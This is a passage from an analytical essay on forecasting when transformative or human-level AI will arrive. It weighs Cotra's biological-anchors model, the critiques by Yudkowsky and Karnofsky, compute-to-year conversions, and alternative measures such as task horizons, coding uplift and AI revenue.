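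Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive once computers could draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how brains compute.

He therefore doesn't expect anyone to build AGI by training a brain-sized network in the way Cotra describes, even with more efficient algorithms. If AGI arrives around 2040, he expects its developers to have used a method nobody knew in 2021. If it arrives in 2025, they might have used a known method, but then a median of 2050 would be wrong.

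Yudkowsky also applies Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, which halves the compute needed every two to three years, to the past. At that rate, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. He finds it absurd to conclude that anyone with 50 times the compute could have matched the AI of 2021 using methods from before deep learning.

Chess supports Yudkowsky on this point. In the comments on his dialogue, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. But old algorithms basically can't reach the standard of 2015 by using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues later found that algorithmic gains in language models also depend on scale, so Yudkowsky was right to distrust a constant rate. Still, an estimate of the compute that old methods would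 require may be informative.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra never assumed developers would use the methods of 2020. She argued that once transformative AI is affordable by one route, somebody may well build it by that route "or any cheaper route". Suppose the 2020 methods need 1e34 FLOP, and someone discovers a method that needs 1e29. Transformative AI would then arrive earlier than the 1e34 figure implies, but 1e34 FLOP would still have been enough.

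On this argument alone, Cotra's probabilities should be too low. But she treated them as a rough central estimate, because safety testing, regulation or a shortage of data could cause delays. She expected the model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI for early dates such as 2025, and to underestimate it for later dates such as 2075, because people would probably have found an entirely different route by then.

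Yudkowsky anticipates part of this reply by having his imaginary Open Philanthropy ask whether the calculation at least provides a soft upper bound on the compute needed. He answers that such a bound assumes the architecture can produce human-level intelligence at all, which he thinks is probably false. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

His opponent then objects that if the old method might not work at any scale, Yudkowsky can't also say that the estimate is predictably too high. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" to this and separates his two claims. The first is that biological estimates provide very little information about dates. The second is that Cotra's dates look too late given his own view of AI, which doesn't rely on those estimates.

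Karnofsky doubts that the exact GPT architecture would be enough, but thinks something fairly close to it would be a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation. So the two mainly disagree about the chance that no amount of compute would be enough. Their disagreement is about what neural networks can do, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition of "human-level". Later progress supports Karnofsky's view, because Transformers trained by gradient descent have gone well beyond GPT-4. But developers also added reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, so nobody has tested the 2020 recipe on its own at that scale.

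### How precise must a bound be?

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky uses Cotra's model to judge which probabilities are defensible, though he agrees with most of the criticisms of her method. He thinks transformative AI is unlikely to come from a single enormous run of trial and error, and expects narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become more general. Climate models try to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, so it can't pinpoint a year.

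| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 a company could afford to train networks ten times the size of a brain on very demanding tasks, and that by 2100 it could afford to repeat all the computation in evolution. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He would normally translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%, but lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

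A vague target is less of a problem for a bound on a probability than for a best guess. On the illustrative curve, which has a median of 1e32 FLOP for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, there is a 98% chance that 1e38 FLOP is enough. The chance is higher under any easier definition of "human-level", so "at least 98%" holds for all of them. But the best guess at 1e29 FLOP is 16% if the system must do all tasks and 63% if it must do only 20% of them. A forecaster who gives a minimum probability therefore only has to be precise about the most demanding definition, while one who gives a maximum, such as Karnofsky's 50% by 2036, has to be precise about the least demanding one.

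The bound depends on whether the method would work at all. If there is a 10% chance that no amount of compute is enough, the 98% falls to 88%. If that chance is 60%, the bound falls to 39%, and more compute cannot raise it above 40%. Yudkowsky's doubt about the architecture is therefore a more serious problem for the bound than the vagueness of "human-level".

The anchors aren't equally good as bounds either. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue that a biological quantity can be an upper bound if researchers quickly find the best algorithm for whatever compute they have. They would then need no more compute than biology used, and less if biology's algorithm isn't the best. But she could not see how this justifies the brain-sized network anchors, which assume that modern algorithms keep working at that size. By her reasoning, Karnofsky's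 figure for 2100, which relies partly on the evolution anchor, has better support than his figure for 2060.

### Judging the requirement by the decision

On an instrumental reading, the compute requirement is just a step in a calculation, and its usefulness depends on the dates and decisions it leads to. Demographers use life expectancy in a similar way. The usual figure for a newborn is calculated as if this year's death rates at every age will stay the same for her whole life. Those rates will change, but the figure is still useful for comparing countries and spotting trends.

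Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy most needed to know whether there was a compelling case that transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was "pretty plausible, tens of percent". Karnofsky had written in 2016 that the chance was at least 10% within 20 years, and Cotra's report was partly a check on that claim.

If so, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI risk and could spend it on more specific projects. It would have a good chance of knowing which institutions would build the system and what kind of architecture they would use. If there had been no plausible story for the next 30 years, Cotra would have favoured slower work, such as reaching high-school students, influencing political parties and broad education. That work would have involved talking to the parents of future AI researchers rather than to current researchers.

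According to Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors*, her model reached 10% by 2031, well before 2036. How much a loose definition matters for such a decision depends on how close the forecaster's probability is to the threshold. The table uses forecasters A and B from the discussion of scoring, whose medians for AI that can do all tasks are 1e32 and 1e36 FLOP. In the table, effective compute starts at 1e26 FLOP and grows tenfold every 2.6 years.

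| Forecaster and threshold | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| A, all cognitive tasks | 24% | 71% |
| A, 20% of tasks | 73% | 97% |
| B, all cognitive tasks | 2% | 22% |
| B, 20% of tasks | 24% | 71% |

A can leave "human-level" vague and still tell the funder that the chance is in the tens of percent. B can do the same over 20 years. But over ten years, B's answer is 2% or 24% depending on the threshold, so the funder has to decide which threshold it cares about.

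Sarma and colleagues would rely less on the probabilities. They recommend using forecasts to build scenarios, much as military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They also suggest triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. This approach works well for a government that can prepare for several contingencies at once. But a funder dividing a limited budget between AI and other risks still needs some idea of how likely each is.

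The instrumental reading also has a weakness, because a forecaster can adjust a loosely defined requirement until the date looks right. The requirement can inform the date only if there are reasons for its value that are independent of that date. Kokotajlo recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that his intuition came first, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

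### When do the errors cancel?

In a 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. This leaves an average near the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Removing all the other anchors would barely change the model's estimates.

A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that this is no defence. The critic gave the example of an economist who predicts growth of 2.5% next year, but whose pessimistic case is the end of the economy through the return of Christ and whose optimistic case is a gift of alien technology. The extremes might cancel out, but they would make a prime minister doubt the economist's judgement about everything in between. The critic thinks the evolution anchor raises the same doubt, because nematodes account for more than 90% of its computation and have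 little to do with how humans evolved.

They also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's new paradigm had arrived. Alexander thinks it hasn't. He thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better, and the first happened. The critic counts reasoning models as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. The critic estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter objected that letting models reason for longer soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

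The critic is right that cancellation in the average doesn't show that the anchors are sound. Nor does that cancellation help much with Open Philanthropy's decision, because the chance of arrival within five or ten years depends on the weights much more than the median does. But the critic goes too far in concluding that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky right, because human-level AI has not clearly arrived and Yudkowsky gave few numerical forecasts to score.

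Independent errors partly cancel when a forecaster multiplies several rough guesses. The critic's example is an estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States from five quantities. If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of two, in a random direction, the product is typically wrong by a factor of just under five. It would be wrong by a factor of 32 if all five errors went the same way. But this works only if every guess is roughly right. If one guess could be wrong by a factor of a million, the product could be wrong by about as much, even if the other guesses are accurate.

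The choice of base algorithms can have no effect on how far a training run falls short of the requirement. Suppose the requirement is 1e32 FLOP with the literal methods of 2020, and algorithms have since improved 100-fold. A run of 1e27 physical FLOP then counts as 1e29, which is three orders of magnitude (OOM) short. If a forecaster instead defines "2020 methods" generously enough to make them ten times as efficient, the requirement falls to 1e31. But the improvement since 2020 also falls to 10-fold, so the run counts as 1e28 and is still three OOM short.

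This works only if the forecaster uses the same definition for both figures and the gain is the same at both scales. *GATE*'s default requirement fails the first condition because it mixes 2020 and 2025 units. Chinchilla's scaling rule fails the second because it saves far more compute in larger runs. A looser capability threshold doesn't cancel out either, because it changes the requirement but not the compute that companies can afford.

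### From orders of magnitude to years

The roboticist Moravec estimated in 1988 that the human brain does about 1e13 operations per second. The imaginary Moravec in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says that an error of three orders of magnitude would shift his forecast by only ten years, or a little over three years per order of magnitude, because computers were improving so quickly. Several commenters thought the dialogue misrepresented the real Moravec by having him predict strong AI for 2010.

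An OOM is worth less time when compute grows faster:

years = error in OOM ÷ log10(yearly growth in effective compute)

Growth of one order of magnitude takes 1.8 years at 3.6-fold a year, the rate Cotra and Davidson expected. It takes just under a year at 10.7-fold a year, Crox's figure for 2020 to 2025.

| Source of the difference | Size | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
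| Mixing 2020 and 2025 units | 2.4 OOM | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| AI that does 20% or 100% of cognitive tasks | 4 OOM | 7.2 years | 3.9 years |
| Medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors | 13 OOM | 23 years | 13 years |

The first row assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. The second uses Davidson's central estimate of the gap between the two thresholds. The difference of four to seven years matters to someone planning for the next decade, but it is small compared with the difference between 2030 and 2100.

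An error in the growth rate often matters more than an error in the compute requirement. Alexander describes the forecast as one about crossing twelve orders of magnitude (OOM), which takes about 22 years at the slower growth rate and 12 at the faster one. Using the wrong rate therefore shifts the forecast by about ten years, while an error of one OOM in the requirement shifts it by only one or two.

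These conversions depend on continued growth. If companies stopped increasing their training compute and only algorithms improved, by threefold a year, crossing the gap between the two thresholds would take more than eight years. At the 1.3-fold rate Cotra assumed, it would take 35 years. A vague threshold would then be one of the largest sources of uncertainty in the forecast.

### Forecasts that leave out the requirement

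A forecaster can extrapolate what AI systems can do instead of estimating how much compute they need. METR's time horizons are the best-known example. Alexander says that systems are approaching tasks that take a person a day. He also reports a guess by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, that AI will need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to seriously improve itself.

Suppose the horizon is now eight hours and doubles every 4.2 months, the UK AI Security Institute's figure. It would reach two working weeks in 14 months and three working months in 25, so the vagueness of the target shifts the date by 11 months, much less than in the compute forecast. But Alexander warns that a horizon on METR's graph doesn't translate perfectly into real work, and the choice of success rate can matter as much as the choice of target.

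This method avoids the 2020 requirement because the measured trend already includes better algorithms, more compute and longer reasoning. But if growth in compute slows, the method gives no estimate of how much the trend will slow. Scores on leading benchmarks also approach the maximum, often within two years of the benchmark's release, as Sarma and colleagues note.

The AI Futures Project has looked for measures closer to actual work. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the "Automated Coder" as its milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One suggestion in the discussion of the update is to track coding uplift, which is roughly how much more coding gets done because programmers have AI. A solid trend in uplift would be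 significantly better evidence than METR's trend.

By August 2026 the project was using such a trend. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), uplift was 1.25 in one survey of Anthropic's employees and 4 in another seven months later. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the project tracks uplift minus one, which rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. After correcting for an unusually strong model, the project estimates a doubling time of 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo uses 5, partly in deference to other researchers. He expects an Automated Coder when uplift reaches 20.

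Going from an uplift of 4 to 20 takes 2.7 doublings of uplift minus one, or about 13 months at Kokotajlo's rate. The threshold in the project's full model is 32, which adds less than four months. Employees probably overestimate their uplift. If they always report twice the true value of uplift minus one, the doubling time stays the same but the milestone is five months further away.

Coding uplift and the Automated Coder also depend on counterfactuals. Uplift compares what programmers do with what they would have done without AI, and the Automated Coder depends on what a company would choose. Researchers can test present-day uplift by giving AI to some programmers and not others, but nobody can afford to test whether 1e34 FLOP would have been enough in 2020.

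Revenue can be measured without such a comparison. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* suggests watching whether income from AI coding will soon exceed the combined income of all software engineers. This threshold is precise, and companies' accounts can show progress towards it. But revenue depends on how much people use and pay for AI as well as on what it can do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish whether a capability exists from how it is deployed and how it affects society, and point out that productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after American factories adopted it. Software can spread much faster, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months.

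| Basis of the forecast | Need to fix the algorithms? | Is the threshold clear? | What can people check before the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | Yes | Only with a specified test | Growth in compute, small training runs |
| Length of tasks | No | Only with a stated length and success rate | New models' horizons |
| Coding uplift | No | Partly, since it depends on what a company would choose | Surveys and experiments |
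| Coding revenue | No | Yes, but it measures sales as well as ability | Companies' accounts |

None of the three alternatives depends on old algorithms, and people can score their predictions before human-level AI arrives. None fully avoids the other two difficulties, because someone still has to decide what uplift, horizon or revenue would amount to human-level AI, and there will be at most one real test of that link. The alternatives are better for forecasting the next few years, as long as their trends hold. A compute requirement is more useful for longer forecasts and for asking what would happen if companies bought fewer chips.

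### What a usable statement includes

"Human-level AI needs about 1e32 FLOP, give or take three orders of magnitude" leaves out most of what a reader needs to use it. A fuller version might be:

> R is the least training compute at which a run would have an even chance of producing a system that can do 80% of the tasks on a named list of remote work. The system can do a task if it succeeds at least half the time using at most 1e19 FLOP for each hour a professional would need. Developers may use the methods published by the end of 2020, the Chinchilla scaling rule, two years of tuning by a team of 100, and any data they can collect in that time. R includes pre-training, reinforcement learning and any teacher models, but not experiments. There is a 10% chance that no amount of compute is enough. Otherwise, the base-10 logarithm of R follows a normal distribution with mean 32 and standard deviation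 3. The mean would be 31 if the system had to do only 60% of the tasks, and 33 if it had to do all of them. A forecaster can estimate a date by comparing R with physical compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms over these methods, measured at a similar scale.

This version names the quantity and gives 1e29 FLOP a 14% chance of being enough. The sentence about 60% and 100% lets people with other thresholds adapt the forecast. The last sentence keeps the requirement and the compute forecast in the same units.

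The target is still somewhat loose, because two teams of 100 might have different ideas. If algorithms improve threefold a year, two years of tuning would cut the compute needed by a factor of nine, which shifts the date by one to two years at the growth rates above. An unexpected discovery could cut it by much more.

A laboratory could also test the statement. If the requirement keeps falling by one OOM for every 20 percentage points, the median for 40% of the tasks is 1e30 FLOP, and the chance that 1e25 FLOP is enough is about 4%. If a laboratory followed these rules and reached 40% with 1e25 FLOP, the forecaster would have good reason to lower the whole curve.
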